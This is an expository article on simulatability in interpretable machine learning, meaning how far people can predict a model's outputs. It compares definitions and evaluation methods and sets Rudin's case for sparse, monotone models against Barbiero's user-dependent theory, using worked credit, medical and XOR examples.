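# Simulatability and user mental models: when people can predict what a model will do

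## What it means for a person to simulate a model

Simulatability is the degree to which a person can work out a model's output for a given input without running the model. The term is used in research on interpretable machine learning, which tries to make sense of programs whose behaviour is learned from data instead of written by a programmer. A model here is a learned rule that turns an input (facts about a borrower, the pixels of a photograph, a typed question) into an output. Some models are short enough to write out in a few lines, while others have billions of adjustable numbers. Researchers care whether people can predict a model's outputs because someone who cannot has little basis for deciding whether to rely on an output or contest it.

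Suppose a lender scores applicants on three facts. Everyone starts at 600 points, gains 10 for each year of average account age, loses 2 for each percentage point of debt ratio (the share of available credit already in use) and loses 30 for each late payment. The lender approves anyone with 560 or more. An applicant whose accounts are five years old on average, with a debt ratio of 40% and one late payment, can work out by hand that her score is 600 + 50 − 80 − 30 = 540, so the lender will refuse her. She can also see that a debt ratio of 30% would give her the 20 more points she needs.

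Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models by logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed curve to get a probability. Borrowers take advantage of this interpretability by asking for a higher credit limit while keeping their spending the same, which improves their debt ratio on paper.

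Now suppose the lender keeps the formula secret, or replaces it with a network of thousands of weights that gives almost the same scores. Whether the applicant can still simulate the model depends on which definition of simulation one uses.

### Predicting, calculating and grasping the whole

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, called a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". They measured correctness as accuracy and efficiency as time. In their pilot study, four men looked at six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and decided which group a new picture belonged to. Jitkrittum (2017) reproduced the results in slides for a reading group. Participants who saw both typical and atypical examples of each group got 87.5% right and took 1.37 minutes per question. With only typical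 examples, they got 75% right and took 1.04 minutes. With every picture available, they got 56% right and took 1.86 minutes. Four participants are too few to establish which condition is best, but the results show that people can be more accurate in one condition and faster in another. Kim and colleagues did not specify how to weigh accuracy against speed.

They also did not specify how the user gets to the answer. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) objects that if the user may use a tool, she can use an identical copy of the network, which would make every network perfectly interpretable. This is why the person must work without running the model. The omission matters little for pictures, because everyone assumes the tool is human eyesight.

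Lipton's version requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. An applicant who has never seen the lender's formula, but can guess her score within a few points after comparing notes with enough friends, does well by Kim's standard but fails Lipton's because she can't work through the calculation. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, though he thinks human limits confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That is still a loose bound, since a minute and a week are four orders of magnitude apart.

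Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, set a still stricter requirement. They call a model simulatable if a human "for whom the interpretation is intended" can internally simulate and reason about its entire decision-making process for any input. Their example is a list of seven rules for estimating the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A doctor reads down the list and stops at the first rule that fits. The list gives a patient over 60 with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) a 58.9% risk of stroke. If that rule doesn't fit, a patient with a cerebrovascular disorder gets 47.8%, and so on down to 8.7% for patients who fit none of the earlier rules.

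Any doctor can run one patient through that list, but reasoning about the whole list reveals things that no single run would. The fourth rule assigns a risk of 15.8% to patients with a narrowed or blocked carotid artery. The fifth assigns 16.0% to patients over 60 with an altered state of consciousness. So a 65-year-old with altered consciousness has a listed risk of 16.0%, but if the doctor also finds a blocked carotid artery, the fourth rule applies first and the listed risk falls to 15.8%. The difference is far too small to matter medically, but a doctor could apply the list correctly for years without noticing that an additional blocked artery can lower a patient's listed risk.

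A person can also predict a model's output without understanding the model. Someone with no idea what an image classifier computes can still predict that a good one will output "dog" for a clear photograph of a dog. Conversely, an applicant may understand the lender's formula as a whole (debt hurts, late payments hurt more, old accounts help a bit) and still get the sum wrong. Simulatability, as defined at the start, concerns the prediction, which a person can reach by stepping through the calculation or by understanding the model as a whole.

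### Model size and the length of one calculation

Even when a person has the full model on paper, it can be "simple enough to follow" either because the whole model is small or because each prediction takes few steps. Lipton uses decision trees to separate the two meanings. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The person starts at the root, answers one question at each fork and reads the output off the leaf at the end. Each extra level of questions roughly doubles the size of the tree but adds only one step to a prediction. A full tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions and 1,024 leaves, but a prediction takes only ten answers. At twenty questions deep, the tree contains over a million questions, and a prediction takes twenty answers.

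Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and one based on the computation needed for a single prediction. The big tree is large, but each prediction takes very little computation. A weighted sum has no such gap, since a thousand inputs mean a thousand weights to know and a thousand multiplications for every prediction. For this sort of reason, Lipton denies that linear models are interpretable just because they are linear. The stroke rules fall somewhere between, because a prediction can take anything from one rule, if the patient fits the first, to the whole list, if the patient fits none.

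Which of the two matters depends on what the person wants to know. An applicant facing the twenty-question tree wants her own result, which she can get from a printed copy in a couple of minutes. A regulator who wants to know whether the tree ever penalises someone for paying off a debt must look at all of it. The size of the tree also matters to the applicant once she asks how a change in her circumstances would affect her result, because a different answer near the root leads to a half of the tree she has never seen.

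### Forward and counterfactual simulation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed the two standard tests that correspond to her questions, what the model will output and what would change it. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and says what must change in the input to get a different output. A refused borrower wants the counterfactual answer to strengthen the next application, as Lipton remarks in the magazine version of his essay.

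Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, altered the counterfactual task. Their participants saw an input and its output, then an edited version of the input, and predicted what the model would do with the edited version. This made it easier to collect responses in bulk than asking people to invent edits. Both tasks are now called counterfactual simulation, but they are not equally hard, because a given edit requires only one more prediction, while finding an edit that works requires a search. With the lender's formula, the search is a single division (20 points short, 2 points for each percentage point of debt, so 10 percentage points). With the twenty-question tree, the applicant would have to look through the approving leaves for one that she could reach.

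### Why a score needs a baseline

In either kind of test, the right answer is whatever the model outputs, even when the model is wrong. If the model is good at its task, a person who is also good at it can score well without understanding the model. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets 90% of them right. A person who knows nothing about the model reads the same reviews and also gets 90% right, with mistakes unrelated to the model's. The person's answers will match the model's on 82% of the reviews, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%.

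To measure whether explanations help people predict a model's output, Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates on two models, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned over $50,000. They chose test items so that the model was right on half and wrong on the other half, so a student who simply gave the true answer would score 50%. They also tested the students on the same items before and after showing them explanations, and credited the explanations only with the change. This baseline was necessary because the students already predicted the model's output correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income before seeing any explanations.

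Researchers compute the gain in different ways. Hase and Bansal subtract the baseline, while *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) divides by it, so that a rise from 50% to 60% counts for more than a rise from 80% to 90%. Some explanations contain the model's output, or something close to it, and a person who reads the answer off the explanation has not simulated the model. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) therefore separate a learning phase, which may include explanations, from a test phase on new inputs, which may not. The score is the share of those new inputs on which the guess matches the model's output.

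Balancing the test items is a weaker safeguard than it looks. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as stand-ins for human participants. They gave the stand-ins only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, with no examples or explanations of the model's behaviour. The stand-ins still scored above 0.7 on several datasets, where perfect knowledge of the true answers would have earned 0.5. To reach 0.7, a stand-in has to match at least 40% of the model's mistakes. Presumably the two systems tend to make the same mistakes on the same items. Human participants may share fewer mistakes with the model than another language model does, but it would be rash to assume they share none. Poché and colleagues recommend that experimenters over-sample the model's errors, so that the score depends more on behaviour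 specific to that model.

A gain over the baseline can also mislead. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had one language model predict another's answers to questions about a passage, with and without the other model's step-by-step reasoning on an earlier question about the same passage. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B raised the rate of exact matches by 24.0 percentage points when the task was to predict Llama itself, and by 18.2 points on average when the task was to predict a different model. Much of the gain therefore came from information about the passage, which would help predict the answers of any competent reader.

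Unaided predictions of the film-review model's output still have some value, since they are right 82% of the time. But the 18% that are wrong include nearly every case in which the model makes a mistake, and those are the cases that a person relying on the model most needs to anticipate.

### The person's expectations and the model's structure

The baseline is meant to subtract knowledge of the task and leave the person's mental model, an internal picture of how a system works that the person uses to predict what it will do. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality to anticipate events. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) formally defines a mental model as a map from each new input to the set of outputs that the person thinks possible. It uses a set because people seldom expect exactly one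 output. For example, the applicant may expect a score between 530 and 550, which is useful, or one under 800, which is safe but uninformative.

The mental models a person can form depend on her hypothesis space, the set of input-output relationships that a learner, human or machine, can consider. Someone who assumes that every fact adds or removes a fixed number of points will never discover a rule under which late payments count only when debt is high. However many examples she sees, she will attribute her wrong predictions to noise.

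On the model's side, a structural property is a general fact about how outputs depend on inputs. Four of them come up constantly, and the lender's formula has them all:

- It is linear: the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so a late payment costs 30 points whether it is the first or the fifth.
- It is additive: the output is a sum of separate effects, one for each input. An additive score need not be linear, because the effects may be curved. The first late payment could cost 60 points and the second only 10.
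- It is monotone: raising a given input never moves the output in the opposite direction, whatever the other inputs are. More debt never helps.
- It is sparse: the output depends on only a few inputs or rules, here three facts out of everything in a credit file.

Doshi-Velez and Kim left open in 2017 whether these properties make a model simulatable. They asked whether it matters that a model combines its parts in linear or monotone ways, and whether some functions are more natural to humans than others. On one view, structure is enough, so any applicant who can read the lender's short, linear formula can predict its output. On another, the structure has to match the user. An applicant who thinks in rules ("two late payments and you're out") may go wrong on a weighted sum that an accountant finds obvious. This view has a formal condition, inference equivariance, which requires that predicting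 in human terms give the same answer as running the model and translating its output. Or perhaps the limit is effort, meaning the number of steps and the number of things to keep in mind at once. A linear formula with forty terms would then be harder to simulate than a nonlinear one with two.

Other researchers use tests on people to choose the property instead of picking one in advance. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and Kim included human participants in the model selection procedure and saw trends towards different measures of simplicity on different datasets. Those trends make it harder to justify using a single property for every dataset.

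## The view that simple structure makes a model understandable

If simple structure makes a model predictable, developers can build it in from the start. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued for this for years. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objects to the common practice of training a black box (a model too complicated for anyone to follow, or one whose owner keeps it secret) and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. If the explanation matched the black box on every input, nobody would need the black box. The explanation must therefore be wrong on some inputs, and the user can't tell which ones.

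Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 facts about a person. CORELS, a program that searches for short lists of rules, produced an alternative with three rules. These rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two models have similar rates of true and false positives. The shorter list is also less prone to clerical error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

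Scoring systems apply the same idea to weighted sums by using only a few inputs and small whole-number weights. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives one for sleep apnoea. A doctor adds 4 points if the patient is 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and 2 more if it is at least 40, then subtracts 6 if the patient is a woman. Anyone who scores above 1 may need a test at a clinic. A 50-year-old woman with a body mass index of 42 scores −2. If she develops high blood pressure, her score rises to 2 and she screens positive, but lowering her body mass index below 40 would bring the score back to 0. A doctor can do this kind of counterfactual simulation in her head, which would be much harder with weights of 53.2, 41.1, 16.3, 23.6 and −61.8.

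### Whether simple models are accurate enough

Simple models would be little use if they predicted badly. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that accurate prediction generally requires more complex methods. In the same paper he observed that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses this effect to dispute his claim that accuracy generally requires complexity. If many different models are nearly as good as the best one, some of them are probably simple. The argument assumes that simple functions can approximate complicated ones and that the outcomes are noisy, as they are in crime or disease. Rudin grants that complex neural networks dominate in vision and language, where the input largely determines the right answer.

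There is decent evidence that simple models predict about as well as complex ones on tables of meaningful facts. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told Breiman that all his models with between 27 and 36 inputs did equally well on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. *MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019) compared a neural network with a scoring system and a decision tree on five datasets. On each dataset, the better of the two simple models either beat the network or came within about two percentage points of it, but the better one wasn't always the same. The scoring system classified every mushroom correctly as poisonous or not, while the network was right on 96%. On income, the scoring system trailed the network by nine points and the tree trailed it by two.

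Finding a good simple model can therefore take a lot of computation. Breiman's tree-building program, from 1984, picks one question at a time and never revises earlier ones. Rudin, Chen and colleagues report that on a standard test problem it built a tree with 16 leaves that got 69% of new cases right. A newer program that weighs the accuracy of the whole tree against its size found one with nine leaves that got 73% right.

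Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. This includes additive models and well-optimised trees. She thinks strictly linear models are often too simple, and says she knows of no model in criminal justice or healthcare where a linear dependence on age is appropriate. The risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, but a linear model would have to subtract as much risk between 60 and 70 as between 20 and 30.

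All of this concerns whether accurate simple models exist, not whether a person can predict their outputs, which depends on what she can work out from their structure.

### What each property lets a person infer

Linear structure makes changes in a model's output easiest to predict. In y = 3a − 2b + 5, raising a by 2 always adds 6 to y, whatever the values of a and b. Raising b by 3 then cancels that increase. Someone who has forgotten the constant can still work out how much any change in a or b will move y.

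In an additive model, an input's effect need not have a constant slope, but it doesn't depend on the other inputs. Suppose such a model outputs 10 when a = 1 and b = 1, 14 when only a rises to 2, and 7 when only b rises to 3. The change in a adds 4 and the change in b subtracts 3, so the output with both changes must be 11. A user can't infer from this what happens when a rises from 2 to 3, because the curve for a may bend. To find out, the user has to look at that curve but can ignore the one for b.

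Murdoch and colleagues describe a case where it helped to read a model one input at a time. Researchers had trained a largely additive model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, using 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. When they looked at the term for asthma, they saw that it lowered the predicted risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals had treated asthmatic patients so aggressively that fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to admit, it would have given these patients lower priority. The model also had terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader has to check separately as heat maps.

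Sparsity lets a person ignore the inputs a model doesn't use. If a score depends on only three of the 40 facts in a file, changing the other 37 doesn't affect it. But to predict the score, the person also needs to know how those three facts affect it, and this can be hard to work out even with few inputs. For example, suppose a model has two switches as inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one is on, and 0 otherwise. Turning on one switch raises the output if the other is off and lowers it if the other is on.

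If people know that a model is monotonic, they can predict which way its output can move and set limits on its value. Suppose that f never falls when a rises and never rises when b rises, and that f(3,1) = 10 and f(5,0) = 16. Then f(4,0) must lie between 10 and 16. Going from (3,1) to (4,0) raises a and lowers b, and neither change can lower the output, so f(4,0) can't be below 10. Going from (4,0) to (5,0) raises a again, so f(4,0) can't be above 16.

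The value of f(5,3) can't exceed 16, since b is higher than in f(5,0). But monotonicity sets no lower limit, and the value could be above or below 10, because a and b are both higher than in f(3,1) and push the output in opposite directions. The linear formula above does determine the net change, since raising a by 2 adds 6 and raising b by 2 subtracts 4, so the output rises by 2. A loan applicant who knows only that the lender's model is monotone knows that paying off debt can't lower her score and that missing a payment can't raise it. If she pays off debt by missing a payment on something else, she can't tell which way her score will go.

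### How developers make a model monotone

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee monotonicity, even when the true relationship is monotone. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, use the example of second-hand cars. With everything else equal, a car's estimated value should never go up with the distance driven, but a model trained on a few noisy examples may break this rule. Gupta and colleagues sort the remedies into four strategies: relabelling the training examples so that they are monotone, penalising violations during training, repairing the model afterwards, and restricting the model to a form that can't violate the rule.

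Penalties are easy to add, but they usually apply only to the examples checked during training. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, call the result soft monotonicity and note that it may not hold for inputs unlike the training data. Hard monotonicity comes from the form of the model and holds for every input, so it is the only kind that is much use to an applicant with an unusual file.

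The simplest hard method restricts a neural network's weights. Each layer of the network takes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a fixed curve. If no weight is negative and no curve falls, raising an input can't lower any later value, including the output. MonoNet keeps every weight positive by applying the exponential function to it, so a stored weight of −2 acts as 0.14.

Requiring non-negative weights can limit which functions a network can represent. The most popular curve, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it bends only upwards. With non-negative weights, a ReLU network can therefore produce only functions that bend upwards. But a lender might want to deduct 60 points for a first late payment and only 10 more for a second. That deduction rises and then flattens, so this kind of network can't represent it. Sartor and colleagues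 proved that the limit goes away if successive layers alternate between curves that flatten on the left and curves that flatten on the right. With three such layers between input and output, a network can fit any finite set of monotone data points.

Gupta and colleagues instead use a lattice, which is a table of outputs at the corners of a grid, with values in between filled in by interpolation. With two inputs, there are four corners. Suppose the outputs are 0 at the bottom left, 1 at the bottom right, and 0.4 at both top corners. Moving right never lowers the output, so the function is monotone in the first input. Moving up raises the output on the left but lowers it on the right, so the function isn't monotone in the second. Training can prevent this decrease by requiring the output at each corner to be at least as large as the output at the corner below it.

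Every number in a lattice is the model's actual output at one of its corners, so a person can read and check it. But the number of corners doubles with each input, and at sixteen inputs, the most in the case studies, there are 65,536, more than anyone will read. People can rely on the monotonicity guarantee without reading any of them, so it can help them reason about models far too large to read in full.

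MonoNet guarantees only that its output is monotone in a small set of features that the network computes in a middle layer. The layers before that are unrestricted. On the income data, one of these features roughly ranked people from married men to women who had never married. A user who knows that the output falls as this feature rises still doesn't know how a change in her working hours would affect the output. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez acknowledge that monotone features alone don't make the model fully interpretable.

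### Why credit and medicine ask for monotone models

In the United States, a lender that refuses an application has to give reasons, and a reason that points the wrong way is worse than no reason. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) argues that every credit model should be monotone in the inputs where experts expect it, because otherwise the explanations for refusals won't be reasonable. In the paper's example, experts expected monotonicity in six of the ten inputs.

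Sources differ on whether regulators require monotonicity. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) says that credit scoring has regulatory requirements for monotone relationships. Tan (2026) describes a weaker requirement in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*. American guidance requires models to be conceptually sound and explainable, and monotonicity is a standard way to satisfy it. Validators would reject a scorecard that gave a lower risk for using more of one's credit, however well it fitted the data. But Tan treats strict monotonicity in every raw input as a choice developers make, not something regulation imposes. Tan's account is more specific and probably safer to rely on.

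Lenders' models often don't meet the strict version because their inputs include summaries of a borrower's history. Suppose one summary is the change in credit use since last month, and the estimated risk rises with it. A borrower who went from 40% to 50% has a change of 10 points. If she had owed more last month and already been at 50%, the change would be zero and her estimated risk would be lower, even though the model is monotone in the summary. An applicant who assumed that more debt never helps would predict this model wrongly.

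Doctors often know the direction of an effect in advance, for instance that a risk increases with age. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) describes falling rule lists, in which the predicted risk only goes down from one rule to the next. The stroke list from the previous section isn't one, because its fifth rule carries a slightly higher risk than its fourth. In a falling list where every condition is the presence of some problem, a further diagnosis can't move the patient down the list, so it can't lower her predicted risk.

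A constraint like this can also hide problems in the training data. If the pneumonia researchers had required that asthma never lower the predicted risk, the model would have been safer to use, but they might not have noticed that the data reflected patients' treatment as well as their illness.

### Points, odds and probabilities

Many of the models that people describe as linear are linear only on a scale that users never see. In logistic regression, the weighted sum is the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

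log(p / (1 − p)) = weighted sum of the inputs + constant

Adding 1 to the sum multiplies the odds by about 2.72. If the probability starts at 0.50, the odds go from 1 to 2.72 and the probability rises to 0.73, an increase of 23 percentage points. If it starts at 0.90, the odds go from 9 to about 24.5 and the probability rises to 0.96, an increase of only 6 points.

One of Rudin's examples in 2018 was a scorecard that predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. It has five items, each worth plus or minus one point. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point and being 40 or older subtracts one, so the model is not linear in age. A table converts the total into a risk: 50.0% for 1 point, 73.1% for 2, 88.1% for 3 and 95.3% for 4. Someone with the table can simulate the model exactly, but someone who has only seen examples may conclude that each of two facts adds 23 percentage points.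 She would then predict that both together raise a person's risk from 50% to 96%, while the scorecard gives 88%.

So the model is no longer linear or additive once its points are converted to a probability. It is still monotonic and sparse, because the conversion curve always rises and adds no new inputs. If the output is a decision, such as approve or refuse, the conversion makes no difference, since a cut-off on the probability is also a cut-off on the points. Additive models that predict probabilities in this way have the same problem, because the height of each input's curve is a contribution to the log-odds rather than to the probability.

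### Why linearity alone is not enough

Lipton regards no family of models as intrinsically interpretable. Like linear models, rule lists and decision trees can grow until they are harder to follow than a compact neural network. A network with two inputs and two units in its middle layer, for example, has only nine numbers to keep track of.

Shortening the formula may only move the difficulty into the inputs. Lipton notes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of neural networks, which can work on nearly raw data. A sum of four statistics doesn't help an applicant much if she can't compute or recognise any of them.

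He also warns that the weights can be fragile. A model may associate flu vaccination with more flu or with less, depending on whether its inputs include old age, infancy or weak immunity. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 frail people are vaccinated, as are 100 of 1,000 healthy people. The vaccine lowers the risk of flu by 5 percentage points in both groups, from 20% to 15% for frail people and from 7% to 2% for healthy people. But most vaccinated people are frail, so 13.7% of the vaccinated catch flu, compared with 8.3% of the unvaccinated. A linear model would subtract 5 points for vaccination if frailty were among its inputs, but add 5.4 if it were not.

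Both models are still simulatable in the strict sense, because anyone with the formula can add 5.4 as easily as she can subtract 5. But if she relies on what she knows about vaccines, or on what she learned from an earlier version of the model, she may predict a change in the wrong direction.

The Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the data equally well, makes this worse. A small change in the data can then lead the training program to a quite different model, as Rudin acknowledges. Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting a sparse set of weights that changes when the data change slightly. An applicant who has worked out her lender's scorecard may have to start again when the lender retrains it, even if the new one is just as short.

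Defenders of simple models can answer much of this criticism well, because they never relied on linearity alone. Rudin, Chen and colleagues recommend sparsity for tables where each input means something by itself, such as age or the number of past strokes, but not for photographs, where a model that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. They also say that sparser isn't always better. For loans, they suggest using several small models, such as one for the length of a person's credit history and another for past defaults, and a larger model to combine the results.

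This reply concedes most of Lipton's point, and it leaves a gap in the evidence. Rudin justifies sparsity by claiming that people can handle at most about seven things at once, give or take two. Hoadley's accurate credit models had at least 27 inputs. A patient applicant might be able to work through one on paper, but by Rudin's figure she couldn't keep it all in mind. The apnoea and arrest scorecards are small enough, with five items each. So evidence that a 30-input scorecard is accurate shouldn't count as evidence that people can simulate it in their heads.

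Rudin calls interpretability domain-specific and does not claim that one structure suits everyone. She says a model's form should make it useful to someone or respect what people know about the subject. She and her colleagues often produce many models that satisfy the known constraints and ask experts in the field to choose among them. The experts' reasons then help refine what counts as interpretable for that problem.

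## The view that understanding depends on the user's hypothesis space

When Rudin asks experts to choose among several simple models, she assumes that people differ in what they find simple. Pietro Barbiero, a computer scientist at IBM Research, has tried with several groups of co-authors to formalize this difference. On their account, a person can simulate a model if it is one of the input-output relationships that the person can consider. Linearity therefore helps only people who think in linear terms.

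Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, introduced the idea with a story about Donald Duck's car. One day the car won't start. Donald sees that the fuel is low, fills the tank and drives off. The next day it won't start even with a full tank, and he has to go to a mechanic, who finds an oil leak. Both face the same car, so how well each understands it must depend partly on what they already know. Barbiero and his co-authors propose a practical criterion, which they compare to Turing's test for machine intelligence: a system is interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs.

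### Two routes to the same answer

Donald's thermostat makes the criterion more precise. It has a wheel with eight positions and a display that runs from 0 to 10, and he has lost the manual. When he turns the wheel to 6, the display goes to 1 and he sweats. When he turns it to 4, the display goes to 2 and he is comfortable. He concludes that a higher wheel position means more heat and a lower number on the display means a hotter room.

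Donald can now find out in two ways whether a wheel position will be comfortable. With the wheel at position 4, he can let the thermostat run, read 2 on the display and translate that as "comfortable". Or he can translate position 4 as "medium heat" and work out for himself that medium heat will be comfortable. If both routes give the same answer for every wheel position, the thermostat satisfies inference equivariance for Donald. In general, translating an input into human terms and predicting from it must give the same result as running the model and translating its output. Mathematicians draw this as a square, with the machine's input and output along the top and the person's along the bottom. They say the square commutes if both routes from top left to bottom right give the same result.

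A bad translation can make this fail even if Donald reasons well. If he reads both 1 and 2 on the display as "comfortable", then at position 6 he will conclude from the display that he will be comfortable, but from his own reasoning that he will be too hot. But he doesn't need to translate from comfort to numbers, because he can predict his comfort without knowing which number on the display goes with "slightly chilly".

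*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretability as inference equivariance. A model is interpretable to a person, through a given translation, if the square commutes for every input, and partly interpretable if it commutes for only some. The paper presents this as a formal version of earlier definitions, including that of Kim, Khanna and Koyejo. It captures the accuracy that Kim and colleagues asked for, but not how long the person takes.

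The definition also gives a reason to be wary of surrogate models, the simple explanatory copies that Rudin objects to. With a surrogate, two squares have to commute, one between the original and the surrogate and another between the surrogate and the person. Suppose a surrogate matches the original on 90% of inputs, and a person predicts the surrogate correctly on 90%. She is guaranteed to be right about the original on only 80% of inputs, because her errors and the surrogate's may fall on different inputs.

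### Why nobody can check every input

To be certain that the square commutes, someone would have to compare the two routes for every possible combination of inputs. With n yes-or-no inputs, there are 2ⁿ combinations.

A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues wrongly say that this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰. An image would need about 17 by 17 pixels to have that many versions. Their argument still holds, because a computer that checked a billion versions a second would need about 40 trillion years for the smaller image.

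Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore add three conditions to inference equivariance. They call all four conditions "symmetries" because each describes something that stays the same under a transformation, and they hypothesise that together they are enough to define an interpretable model.

Information invariance shrinks the table by requiring a smaller set of features that keeps everything in the input that matters for the output. If ten yes-or-no features can replace the 100 pixels without losing any of that information, the table needs only 1,024 rows.

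Concept closure requires the features a model uses to have the same meaning in the model as they do for the person, so that "red" covers the same things for both. A short decision tree over individual pixels fails this condition because people have no concept that corresponds to a single pixel.

### Matching the model's structure to the user

The remaining condition, structural invariance, requires the model to get from those features to its output in a way that has the structural properties defining the user's hypothesis space. For example, a user who can reason only in linear terms needs a linear model, and one who thinks in rules needs a model made of rules. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that linearity, monotonicity and sparsity are properties a developer chooses to match a particular user, rather than first principles of interpretability.

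The 2025 papers used an earlier, looser version of this condition, called functional transparency. It requires a user to understand the form of a model's formula as well as its inputs and outputs, so that she can follow what happens when a number in the formula changes. If a lender began to deduct 3 points instead of 2 for each percentage point of debt, an applicant who understood the formula could work out her new score without seeing new examples, while one who had only memorised many old scores could not.

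In practice, a developer would start from the user's hypothesis space and train only models that belong to it. This excludes many models that other researchers consider interpretable. Some models, for instance, identify clear concepts in a photograph, such as "striped" or "has wings", and then pass those concepts through an unrestricted neural network to get an answer. A user may understand every concept and still not know how the network combines them.

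One of the paper's examples fits the theory badly. Barbiero and colleagues say that unconstrained neural networks are not interpretable for medical risk scoring because monotonicity is a critical requirement. But that requirement comes from what doctors know about disease. It doesn't follow that any particular doctor thinks in monotone functions or could predict a monotone model.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a successor by largely the same group, describes each hypothesis space by an operation that leaves its members unchanged. For linear functions, the operation replaces the value at each point with the average of the values an equal distance to either side. Under the lender's formula from the first section, an applicant with five-year-old accounts and one late payment scores 560 at a debt ratio of 30%, 540 at 40% and 520 at 50%. The average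 of 560 and 520 is 540, so the operation leaves the score at 40% unchanged, as it must for a linear function.

The curved rule for late payments deducts 60 points for the first and 10 more for the second. It fails the check because the deduction for one late payment is 60, but the average of the deductions for none and two is 35. The function c² also fails, because the average of its values at c + δ and c − δ is c² + δ², which is too high by δ² for every c.

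Developers can penalise such gaps during training or choose a type of model that can't have them. A similar test applies to sparsity: shifting an ignored input must not change the output. Barbiero and colleagues criticise Rudin for treating sparsity as a central principle of interpretability, though they support the criticism with her remark that sparsity is useful in some domains and not in others.

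### A student, a researcher and two switches

The example that carries most of the argument in *Position* is exclusive or, usually written XOR. This is the two-switch rule from the previous section with some randomness added: the output is probably 1 if exactly one switch is on, and probably 0 otherwise. The paper leaves the strength of the effect general. With one convenient choice of numbers, and with a and b equal to 1 when their switches are on and 0 when they are off, the rule is

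log-odds of a 1 = 4(a + b − 2ab) − 2

The log-odds are −2 when the switches agree and 2 when they differ, which correspond to probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88.

The student in the example can consider only linear formulas for the log-odds, with a weight for a, a weight for b and a constant. Suppose she has seen what the model does in every case except the one where both switches are on. With both off, the log-odds are −2, so the constant must be −2. Each switch on its own raises them to 2, so each weight must be 4. With both on, she therefore expects log-odds of 4 + 4 − 2 = 6, or a probability of 0.998.

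The researcher can also use the term max(0, a + b − 1), which equals 1 when both switches are on and 0 otherwise. If she gives it a weight of −8 and keeps the student's other numbers, the log-odds with both switches on are 4 + 4 − 8 − 2 = −2, the same as in the model.

| a | b | Model's probability of a 1 | Student, after the first three rows | Researcher, with weights 4, 4, −8 and constant −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
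| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.12 |

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the model satisfies inference equivariance for the researcher, who can consider a rule of this kind, but not for the student, who can't. They are right about the student, and more evidence wouldn't help her. If she sees all four rows and fits the best linear formula to them, she gets a probability of 0.5 in every row, so she goes from three correct predictions to none.

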